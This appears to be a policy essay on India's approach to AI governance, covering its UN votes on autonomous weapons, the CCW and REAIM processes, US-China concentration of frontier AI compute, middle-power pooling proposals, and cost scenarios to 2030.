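The totals below are the UN General Assembly's, from its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and its records for 2024 and 2025. For 2024 and 2025, the last column gives India's vote in the committee.

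| Resolution | Adopted | For | Against | Abstaining | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | December 22, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against |
| 79/62 | December 2, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| 80/57 | December 1, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | For |

The other three countries that voted against in 2023 were Belarus, Mali and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty. China, Israel and Iran abstained, so India took a harder line than China, its main rival.

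India abstained on a 2024 resolution that created a new UN forum on autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch reported. In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*, the Permanent Mission of India (2024) objected to "parallel mandates and processes" because a group of experts in Geneva was already working on the subject. It also objected to "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement". India voted against a paragraph that applied human rights law and international criminal law to these weapons. It has not joined the International Criminal Court.

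The sponsors then changed the text, and the 2025 version, UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, affirms that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons, without singling out criminal law. It also asks the states in the Geneva talks to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". India voted for the resolution, and in its 2025 explanation the Permanent Mission of India thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate India's concerns. India still abstained on the paragraph about human rights law.

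The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but that total does not show how India voted.

### Why India prefers the Geneva talks

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties set up the group of experts on autonomous weapons, and the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the group's first sessions in 2017 and 2018. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them, including India, can block a rule.

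India says the CCW's advantage is its balance "between military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". A ban would remove the military side of that balance, and India has never joined the states that want one. In its 2025 explanation, India also stressed that the experts were preparing an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves room for a political declaration instead of a treaty.

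India's policy on landmines is a good guide to what it wants on autonomous weapons. In the 1990s, states that thought the CCW's rules on mines were too weak negotiated a complete ban outside it, the 1997 Ottawa treaty. India did not join. It accepts the CCW's mine protocol, has stopped making mines that detectors cannot find, and has suspended exports. But it says it can give up mines only when other technology does the same defensive job at a reasonable cost, and it praises the protocol for respecting the needs of states "with long borders". The same governments could also move autonomous weapons out of the CCW, and the New York forum looked like a first step.

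A serious argument for India's choice of forum is that all the main military powers belong to the CCW, whereas a ban signed only by countries without autonomous weapons would not change how those powers fight. But governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on any binding rule, and this delay suits any country that is developing them.

In early September 2026, the expert group reached consensus on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On November 21, after a week of negotiations, the parties agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments had refused to accept the word "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia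 and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

India got nearly everything it had asked for. The work stays in its preferred forum, decisions still require consensus, and the parties have not settled whether the rules will be legally binding. India will find it harder to say that talks are premature if the parties have a draft in 2028.

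### The military AI summits

A separate series of summits started by the Netherlands and South Korea, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers all military uses of AI, including intelligence, logistics and planning. Each summit ended with a non-binding document for governments to endorse, and India has endorsed none of the three.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing countries | United States | China | India |
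|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No | No |

The first two totals come from RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed immediately, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including Pakistan.

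The 20 principles in the 2026 document are undemanding. They affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Under the principles, governments should share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". REAIM (2026) opens with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger and protecting civilians better.

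Two weeks later, at its own summit, India won US and Chinese support for the New Delhi Declaration on civilian AI, which is also non-binding. So India does not object to voluntary texts as such. Unlike that declaration, the REAIM documents are about weapons and were written by other governments.

Authorship cannot be the whole reason either, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsor a UN resolution on AI in the military domain, and India voted for it in 2025. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology,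 as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The UN's procedure probably made that vote easier for India. At a REAIM summit, a government must endorse or decline the whole document, but in the First Committee it can request separate votes on single paragraphs, support the rest and record its reservations. India abstained on two paragraphs of the military AI resolution. The Permanent Mission of India (2025) explained the abstentions in *India's Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING) Other Disarmament Measures*. In India's view, humanitarian law governs armed conflict, and human rights law imposes no duties there, even where armies use new technology such as AI.

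This is a large reservation because human rights law restricts killing more tightly than humanitarian law, the law of war. Under humanitarian law, a soldier may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, provided the attack spares civilians as far as possible. Human rights law normally allows killing only when there is no other way to protect life, and it expects the state to investigate deaths. A machine that selects people as targets would struggle to meet the human rights standard. India has fought insurgents on its own territory for decades, notably in Kashmir, where it has strong reasons to prefer humanitarian law.

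### Rivals, drones and other countries' wording

India has disputed borders with Pakistan and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2013, which makes military sense for a country weaker than India. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and both used large numbers of drones. India used Israeli-made loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, against Pakistani air defences. A ban could cover weapons India already owns, depending on its definitions, so India has a practical reason for insisting that the definitions be settled first.

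India is also wary of regional arms limits, because a limit based on a comparison with Pakistan would leave it too weak against China. In early November 2026 the First Committee passed a resolution on regional arms control from Pakistan and Belarus by 180 votes to 2. India and Israel voted against it, and India cited cross-border security concerns, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). India had called the idea of keeping a regional balance of forces "both unrealistic and unacceptable" in the Permanent Mission of India's *India's EoVs delivered at the 79th UNGA First Committee* (2024).

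India's second interest is in its own military AI programmes. Human Rights Watch lists it with China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as a country investing heavily in autonomous weapons for use in the air, on land and at sea. The defence ministry set up a Defence AI Council and a project agency in 2019, earmarked about Rs 100 crore (about $11 million) a year for AI projects, and presented 75 military AI products in 2022. That budget is tiny for a large military power, so India has more to protect in the systems it hopes to build, and in those it buys from countries such as Israel, than in those its own laboratories have produced.

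India is also quick to reject other countries' wording. It voted for a resolution against placing weapons in space but opposed one paragraph because it contained "a community of shared future for humankind", a phrase that China's leader, Xi Jinping, often uses. The Permanent Mission of India called the phrase part of a political ideology. India has not endorsed the American-led 2023 political declaration on military AI either, so its resistance extends beyond China.

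These interests explain India's caution better than they explain its change of vote, since its rivalry with China and Pakistan was at least as strong in 2025 as in 2023. But the resolution had changed, and now sent the work back to the forum where India has a veto. India seems to object more to talks it cannot block than to discussing these weapons.

### The UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

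In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews evidence on the technology's benefits and dangers, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings. They cover only civilian AI and cannot make rules.

On February 12, 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. Members serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. India's member is Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras (United Nations in India, *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*). He also sits on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report and chaired the committee that wrote India's Guidelines. One person thus links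 India to most of the international scientific work on AI risk, which gives the country a consistent and expert voice but also suggests that few Indian specialists do this work.

India welcomed the panel cautiously. On June 19, 2026, Harish Parvathaneni, India's ambassador to the UN in New York, told the panel's two chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, that its work must stay "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States" (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The ambassador also aligned India with a statement by the Group of 77, the UN's bloc of more than 130 developing countries. As in the talks on weapons, India wanted governments to keep control of the process.

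The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Kirti Vardhan Singh argued in Geneva that month that developing countries must first close their capacity gaps, which is close to the Group of 77's position. When the Assembly voted on the panel in February, Uruguay, speaking for the group, asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair share in "shaping the future of AI governance".

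India also has a platform in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa, which it chairs in 2026. In July 2025, when Brazil was chair, the group's leaders adopted a statement in Rio de Janeiro calling for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance, respect for national sovereignty, and wider access to AI for developing countries. India could sign this easily, since the last two points are also themes of the New Delhi Declaration. BRICS is a poor place to write rules on weapons, because Russia is a member and has opposed all three UN resolutions on autonomous weapons.

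### Does India vote with the Global South?

India often presents itself as a voice of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its votes on civilian AI support this. It sided with the Group of 77 on the scientific panel, and it makes the same arguments as the group about access and capacity.

In 2023 India and Mali were the only members of the Group of 77 to vote against that year's resolution on autonomous weapons. Eight others abstained (Iran, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria and the United Arab Emirates), and the rest of the group's members that voted supported it. In 2024 India abstained, while Algeria, Angola and Bangladesh voted in favour. In 2025 India voted with the majority on the resolution as a whole, but it was one of nine countries in the committee that abstained on a paragraph applying human rights law to these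 weapons, which 140 countries supported and none opposed.

Most developing countries have no prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons and could face them in the hands of a richer neighbour or an armed group, so they would lose little from a ban. India is one of the few that could build them, and its interests here are closer to those of Israel or Türkiye than to those of Ghana.

India was more typical in not endorsing the 2026 REAIM document. Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal were the only African countries to endorse it, and neither Brazil nor Indonesia did. Governments had different reasons for not endorsing it, so India's position does not represent theirs. Some want a binding treaty and see little use in another voluntary text, whereas India has kept its distance from both kinds of agreement.

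## Is frontier AI a race between two countries?

India votes at the UN as one power among many, but a lot of people who work on frontier AI think only two powers matter. They argue that a frontier model takes so many chips that only companies with very large revenues can train one, and the companies with the best models earn the most. Those companies then use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, so their lead can keep growing. Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, calls these "recursive effects". On this view, only the United States and China have companies far enough ahead to benefit, so every other country will have to buy from one of them and accept what those two decide.

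People who hold this two-pole view draw different conclusions from it. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, proposed fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and more exports of American AI. Perrigo reports that Michael Kratsios, speaking at the New Delhi summit, called America "the only AI superpower willing and able" to help other countries towards sovereignty. In *No Red Flags*, a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis about smuggled chips and new export controls, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote that "The Intelligence War has begun". Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, urges AI middle powers to import frontier systems instead of trying to replace them.

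The narrative combines five claims:

- American and Chinese companies train the frontier models.
- The two countries have nearly all the compute.
- They supply the researchers and chips that frontier AI needs.
- Their own people and businesses are the users who matter.
- Their governments and companies set the rules.

The claims about models and compute hold up much better than the other three.

### Frontier models and compute

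American and Chinese companies train almost all frontier models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up, for each year, the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models. If organisations from several countries built a model together, its compute is split equally among those countries. In the August 2026 version, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute.

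Counting models gives smaller countries a bigger share than adding up compute, because the largest models account for most of the compute. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). These numbers are a little higher than Stanford HAI's, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list.

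Poleg's chart leaves out every model without a compute estimate, and the leading companies now publish very little about their training. Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The chart also assigns each model to its developer's country, so a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would count as American.

Analysts measure each country's compute in several ways, and the results differ mainly for China. A dash marks a missing figure.

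| Measure | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| AI compute added since 2022, by destination | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| AI compute owned, by company | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | – |
| AI power capacity in gigawatts | 2026 | – | About 11% | Europe about 5% |
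| Forecast power capacity in gigawatts | 2031 | Just under 70% | About 15% | About 16% |

The May 2025 figures come from a list of individual clusters that Epoch AI compiled from public reports. The list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Chinese companies publish less about their clusters than American companies do, so the Federal Reserve treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

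Customs records are a better source, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips and trade data show where the chips go next. By this measure, the American share is still rising, and it reached 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is larger, about 18%, when measured by the number of chips instead of performance, because many of its chips are less powerful.

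The ownership figures come from chip makers' sales and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that bought them, does not record their location, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

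Smuggling is an important source of AI chips for China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into the country through 2025, with a median of 660,000. One sign of this is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Adding the median to the chips that Chinese companies bought openly would raise their share of the world total from about 5% to 8 or 9%. Nanos and colleagues put the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, or about a million H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not cover.

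Even with generous allowances for all this, China is a distant second to the United States, which has several times as much compute. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, has a large data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The gap is likely to grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

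China counts as the other pole because of its models. Kimi K2.7, for example, matched Fable 5 in the test behind the June 2026 suspension. If a country with perhaps a tenth of the world's compute can stay within months of the frontier, compute shares predict model quality less well than the two-pole narrative implies. Leicht argues that following closely was possible while the compute gap was small and will get much harder as it widens. The Huawei forecast partly supports him, but his prediction has not yet come true.

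### Companies and countries

National shares also don't show which companies control the chips. The five American companies with the most AI compute raised their share of the world total from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the total, roughly five times what all Chinese companies had bought openly.

OpenAI owns few chips, but at the end of 2025 it was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, more than Chinese companies owned, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute in operation. The rest served advertising systems, smaller developers and cloud customers, among others.

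American laboratories mostly compete with one another. They poach each other's staff and outbid each other for chips, though they also do business together. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent a whole data centre and part of another. The race to build better models would probably continue even if China dropped out, because the companies are competing for customers.

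The American government can still overrule any of these companies. Its June 2026 order switched off Anthropic's two newest models worldwide, and Leicht writes that officials had also intervened when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to an earlier model. But Anthropic chose that model's original users itself, and they included no foreign firms or governments. An Indian bank that wants a restricted model therefore needs the agreement of both the company and the American government.

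### Chips, the Gulf and researchers

The United States and China both depend on other countries for chips. The most advanced chips need Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind. Epoch AI modelled a halt in supplies from Taiwan and found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. American chip makers also depend on China, which supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials they use and has about 90% of the rare earths needed for semiconductors, according to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

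*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and records each country's positions both by where the companies involved are headquartered and by where the work happens. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Neither kind of link guarantees the government any control. India has both kinds, through Sarvam, an Indian company, and Meta's planned centre at Jamnagar.

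The Gulf states have gone furthest in hosting other countries' AI. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned clusters includes several large Saudi sites and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is to build the campus, and American companies are to help run it. The campus would give the UAE more AI capacity than most of Europe, though American companies would control much of that capacity. The war between the United States and Iran has made these plans less certain. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not stop the worldwide build-out.

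The same list shows why planned clusters are a poor guide. It includes a 1-gigawatt supercomputer that Reliance plans to have at Jamnagar by 2027, with about 450,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's researchers calculated the number of chips from the power. That entry accounts for nearly all of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that TRG Datacenters credited to India. Meta's lease, the firmest part of the project, covers only 168 megawatts.

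Frontier AI is hard to describe as a race between two countries because so many researchers work outside the country where they trained. In MacroPolo's 2022 sample, people with first degrees from the United States or China made up three-quarters of the leading AI researchers at American institutions, with about as many from China as from the United States. India contributes a smaller group, most of whom also work abroad. Stricter American visa policy could change this pattern faster than any Chinese policy, since the researchers China keeps at home were never available to American laboratories.

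### Users, open models and rules

India matters as a place where people use frontier AI because it has so many ChatGPT users. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the IT company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, wants India to become the "use-case capital of the world", according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*, a summary of a summit session. He argues that spreading a technology takes institutions, policy and trust, and that Aadhaar and India's digital payment system show the country can reach a billion people. Wide use does not automatically bring influence, because developers listen to customers who pay a lot or could easily leave, and free users fit neither description.

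A country that can download a good open-weight model does not have to pick a side permanently. Brookings argues that near-frontier Chinese models, which anyone can obtain at very little cost, weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. But this depends on companies continuing to release new models, and Leicht thinks Chinese companies are starting to abandon open releases. If he is right, the models India stores today will slowly fall behind, and its only option will again be to buy from a few companies.

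Control over the rules is also less concentrated than control over the models, because the EU has binding duties for developers too. It is uncertain how far those duties will affect products sold elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues give arguments on both sides. When Europe passed its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems once and used them everywhere. An AI company can instead sell the same model in every country and write the extra documents only for Europe. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code may find it cheaper to follow them worldwide. Indians would then benefit from European safety work without India passing a law.

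Smaller countries have helped write some international rules, though India has often been absent. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty. Five were Latin American and none was South Asian. A lack of frontier developers does not explain India's absence, since none of the Latin American states had one either.

### Leicht's permanent periphery

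Leicht accepts most of the two-pole narrative and thinks middle powers should be far more frightened by it. He assumes that AI keeps improving quickly, that American companies earn most of the money from it, and that it comes to dominate economic and military affairs. On those assumptions, a country without a frontier developer suffers the disruption without getting a fair share of the benefits. Foreign criminals can use the best models against its citizens, and foreign competitors can use them to undercut its exporters. Its companies may get the models late or not at all, because American developers have reason to favour trusted American customers. Rivals can copy a model by training on its answers, users can misuse it, and there may not be enough chips to serve everyone.

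He calls the result a permanent periphery instead of an underclass because life there could be comfortable. People would still get richer, but much more slowly than Americans, and their governments would lose the means to influence anything. He thinks countries would most likely end up there by seeking self-sufficiency. A government favours domestic models in its own offices, then adds barriers against foreign ones. Companies that use the weaker models become less competitive and ask for protection too. India's plan to steer critical public sectors towards domestic models could be an early step in this process if it spread from defence to banks and exporters.

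Leicht suggests that a country could offer land, electricity and political support for American data centres in return for guaranteed use of frontier models. Leicht also argues for strengthening industries that AI will need but cannot easily replace, such as chip equipment, precision manufacturing and, in India's case, medicines. An AI system may design a drug in minutes, but people still have to test it and manufacture it in bulk.

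How much of this applies to India depends on whether being a few months behind matters. Leicht argues convincingly that it does in cyber attack and defence, where a model fails if it is worse than the opponent's. Financial trading is similar. But in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he conceded that a short lag may hardly matter in research for now, since a factory can take two years to bring a new material to market. It matters even less for reading court records or answering farmers' questions, where a model needs to be good enough and cheap. Most of what the Indian government wants from AI is of this kind, but a lag matters more for defending the banks and power grids that everything else relies on.

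His proposed trade also looks less secure after the June suspension. Leicht argues that Washington would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose useful compute that American companies had already paid for. But hosting the servers would not have protected India from the June order. Nobody has yet tested a deal with a written guarantee. India would need a guarantee that covered government orders as well as commercial disputes, and an American company may be unable to promise that. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that middle-income countries could host data centres and label data but gain no say in governing the technology.

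Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, rejects the choice between building a frontier model and being "a customer forever". He considers a country sovereign if it can keep working when something outside its control changes, such as a price, a licence or an embargo. By 2030 he wants India to have at least two credible domestic models, a strong export industry in AI services, and tested fallback systems for critical services. He also wants more money for older forecasting software, which predicts demand or machine failures and already pays for itself. This plan is affordable and deals well with a sudden loss of access. It does not address Leicht's worry about slow relative decline, because a hospital can keep running through an embargo while the country's software exporters lose their customers.

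Singh and Sengupta try to calculate how much dependence a country should accept. In their model a government chooses a level of openness, O, between 0 (complete isolation) and 1 (full participation in foreign clouds, models and research). Benefits rise with openness but at a slowing rate, while the risk from exposure rises steadily. Setting the extra benefit equal to the extra risk and solving for O gives:

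best O = (1 − α) × g ÷ (λ × p) − 1 ÷ k

α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, g is the size of the benefits, and k controls how quickly they level off. p is the cost of exposure, and λ is how much the government minds it. Suppose the first term is 1.2 and 1 ÷ k is 0.5, so the best level is 0.7. If a shock like the June order raises p by half, the first term falls to 0.8 and the best level to 0.3. A fairly small change in how officials judge the risk can therefore justify a large retreat.

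The numbers are invented, but a more serious weakness is that the formula uses a single p for every kind of openness. Renting Claude by the month and downloading an open-weight model are both forms of openness, but only the rented access can be cut off overnight. A better version would give each kind its own risk, and would probably favor India using foreign open-weight models freely and being more careful about closed ones.

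### Pooling what middle powers have

Several writers think middle powers could achieve together what none can alone. The most ambitious proposal is a joint frontier developer. Leicht estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies roughly $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The developer would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-generation chips. If each chip used as much power as Epoch AI assumed for Reliance's planned data centre, together they would draw nearly 7 gigawatts, about five times the capacity of all India's data centres in early 2026.

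He told Reed that the richest American allies could afford the project but probably won't do it. No finance ministry wants to borrow on that scale for something with no clear customers. The project would also depend on the United States, which could refuse to sell the chips, restrict the coding models that researchers now rely on, or retaliate over trade and defence.

guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, a reply to Leicht published on Substack, suggests a cheaper first step. Countries that control scarce parts of the supply chain, such as Dutch lithography and South Korean memory, would bargain together for guaranteed access to American models. The difficulty is that the Netherlands has already held the best card and gained very little. ASML's monopoly mostly brought more American pressure over its sales to China, because Washington could threaten Dutch interests in defence, finance and trade.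 guywj's answer is that a group would have more cards to play than one country. That may be true, but the United States could try to split the group with separate offers, and a joint developer would face the same threat.

Brookings proposes that countries share some of the work, including large training runs, compute, testing and public procurement, while each keeps control of its own applications. Governments would promise to buy from one another, which would give companies enough customers to raise money. The focus would be on hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where buyers care about who controls the system and may pay more for a trusted supplier. Brookings puts the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years, while European and national funds can plausibly provide tens of billions. Japan's new Noetra project also shows the limits of the approach, because its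 27,500 planned GPUs will come from Nvidia.

India is missing from most of these lists. Leicht names Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea as possible partners. Brookings focuses on Europe, Japan and South Korea, and the scarce assets that guywj lists belong to European countries, Canada, Japan and South Korea. India has no equivalent of ASML. It could offer a very large market, engineers, data in many languages and places to build, but the other countries could more easily do without these. India is also poorer and is outside most of the military alliances that hold the proposed groups together.

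Joint testing is probably the easiest way for India to take part. Its Safety Institute has a tiny budget, and a test for dangerous cyber abilities costs no more when ten governments use the results. India could contribute tests in its own languages, where other countries have little expertise. A shared institute would also have a better chance of getting early access to models than India's institute would alone. Joint testing would not give India a frontier model, but it would help India find out about a dangerous one in time.

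### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge has a different objection to the two-pole narrative, which is that describing AI as a race is itself dangerous. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that if each side believes the other is racing, both have reason to cut corners on safety and distrust offers of cooperation, so talk of a race can start one that neither side had planned. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he examined claims that America and China are racing to build superintelligence and found little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing it. Chinese policy put more weight on spreading AI through industry.

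Events in 2026 fit the idea that policy can help create the two poles. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the draft described Pax Silica, which India joined in February, as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether anyone sent the letter. If the United States enforced this position, countries that now work with both sides would have to choose, which would bring the world closer to the two-pole narrative. The draft did not name China, so enforcing it could also discourage the joint projects among middle powers that Brookings wants.

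Export controls may work in a similar way. American officials justified them by pointing to the rivalry with China, and the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to build their own chips. Europe 2031 describes China as actively separating its compute from the West's.

The objection has limits. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 because customers and investors were paying for it, and different rhetoric in Washington would not have stopped that. Chinese demand for compute is also real, as the smuggling shows. But the smuggling does not show what the chips are for, since a company needs them to serve ordinary customers as well as to pursue superintelligence. China's small share of compute could likewise mean either that the government never wanted to race or that American controls stopped it.

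The two sides disagree most about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. If AI systems can soon improve themselves with little human help, a lead of a few months might matter a great deal, and governments would be right to worry about it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, puts this possibility at the center of the American argument over controls on China. If progress stays gradual and other developers can copy it, countries will keep competing without any of them winning for good. Treating AI as a race is dangerous for India in either case, because a government that believes it must choose a side quickly will give away land, data and votes for less in return than one that thinks it has time to bargain.

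### Three Indian futures to 2030

India could become mainly a large user of frontier AI, a host of other people's compute, or a frontier developer. These roles can overlap, but each depends on different conditions.

| Future | Conditions outside India | Conditions inside India |
|---|---|---|
| Large user | American companies keep selling their best models to foreigners, or open-weight models stay close behind | Businesses and public services change how they work, and critical services have tested substitutes |
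| Host of compute | Foreign demand keeps growing, and American rules keep allowing chip exports | Projects get electricity and permits on time, and India secures a share of the compute |
| Frontier developer | Washington allows India to buy very large numbers of chips | One developer gets billions of dollars a year, a single large cluster and experienced researchers |

India is already a large user of AI, and only a long loss of access would change that. How much it will gain is uncertain. At the New Delhi summit Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested that advanced AI might bring India economic growth of 25% a year, compared with 10% in rich countries, and admitted that the numbers might "sound absurd". These are the hopes of someone who sells AI, and they leave out the software workers whose jobs the same tools threaten. If Indian IT companies use AI to take on much more work, wide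 use could bring in money for many other things. But if their clients use AI to do the work themselves, India could have hundreds of millions of users and a smaller export industry.

The second future has firm contracts behind it but depends on how quickly projects get power. That was the most important factor in the Carnegie Endowment's model, and India can improve it. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. The Indian announcements it lists total 5 gigawatts, more than three times the current capacity of all the country's data centres. Even if companies built all of them by 2031, India would have about 1.4% of the world total.

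That share would not make India a major AI power, but 5 gigawatts would be very useful to Indian developers if they could use part of it. A guaranteed 2% of the GPU-hours would be equivalent to 100 megawatts of capacity, enough to run about 67,000 H100s, which is more than the whole state pool. Nobody has agreed to such a guarantee, and without one India could meet every construction target and still gain mainly rent, taxes and a few permanent jobs.

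The cost of becoming a frontier developer depends on what the word means. Renting enough compute to reach the SB 53 threshold would cost only about $140 million, but the largest runs now go well beyond it. At the same $2 per GPU-hour, a run ten times as large, 10^27 operations, would cost:

700 million GPU-hours × $2 = $1.4 billion

That agrees with Shaastra's figure of more than $1 billion for a frontier model. It is probably a little low, because GPU prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

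Frontier models will also take more compute to train by 2030. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold each year until early 2025, and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If training compute doubled every year from 10^27 FLOP, one run in 2030 would cost about $8 billion; if it quadrupled, one run would cost about $125 billion. Epoch AI doubts that the faster growth can last unless AI starts to transform the economy, so the lower estimate is more plausible, though still a guess.

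| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Renting compute for one 10^26 run | $0.14 billion | Once |
| Renting compute for one 10^27 run | $1.4 billion | Once |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | $16 billion in 2025, $50 billion planned for 2026 | Yearly |
| Leicht's joint project for allied democracies | $500 billion | Four years |
| IndiaAI Mission, all seven pillars | $1.2 billion | Five years |
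| IndiaAI Mission, 2026–27 budget | $0.11 billion | One year |
| National Frontier AI and Compute Fund, under discussion | $2.3 billion | Not set |

In 2026, OpenAI plans to spend about as much on compute every nine days as the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. A country that saved up for one training run would have one model, which would be out of date within a year.

An Indian developer could well pass 10^26 operations before 2030, especially if the government gave most of the fund under discussion to one team. India would then have a frontier developer under California's definition and would no longer be an AI middle power as Schwab and colleagues define the term. But the best models might by then have used a hundred times as much compute, so Leicht would see little importance in the new status. The team's experience would still be valuable.

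Keeping up with the frontier would take private money. Reliance and Jio's summit pledge works out at nearly $16 billion a year, about what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, but it covers much more than AI chips. So far the group's most definite step has been to build a data centre for Meta, which pays rent whether or not anyone in India learns to train a frontier model. To invest in an Indian model instead, Reliance would have to believe that the model could earn more than renting data centres to American companies.
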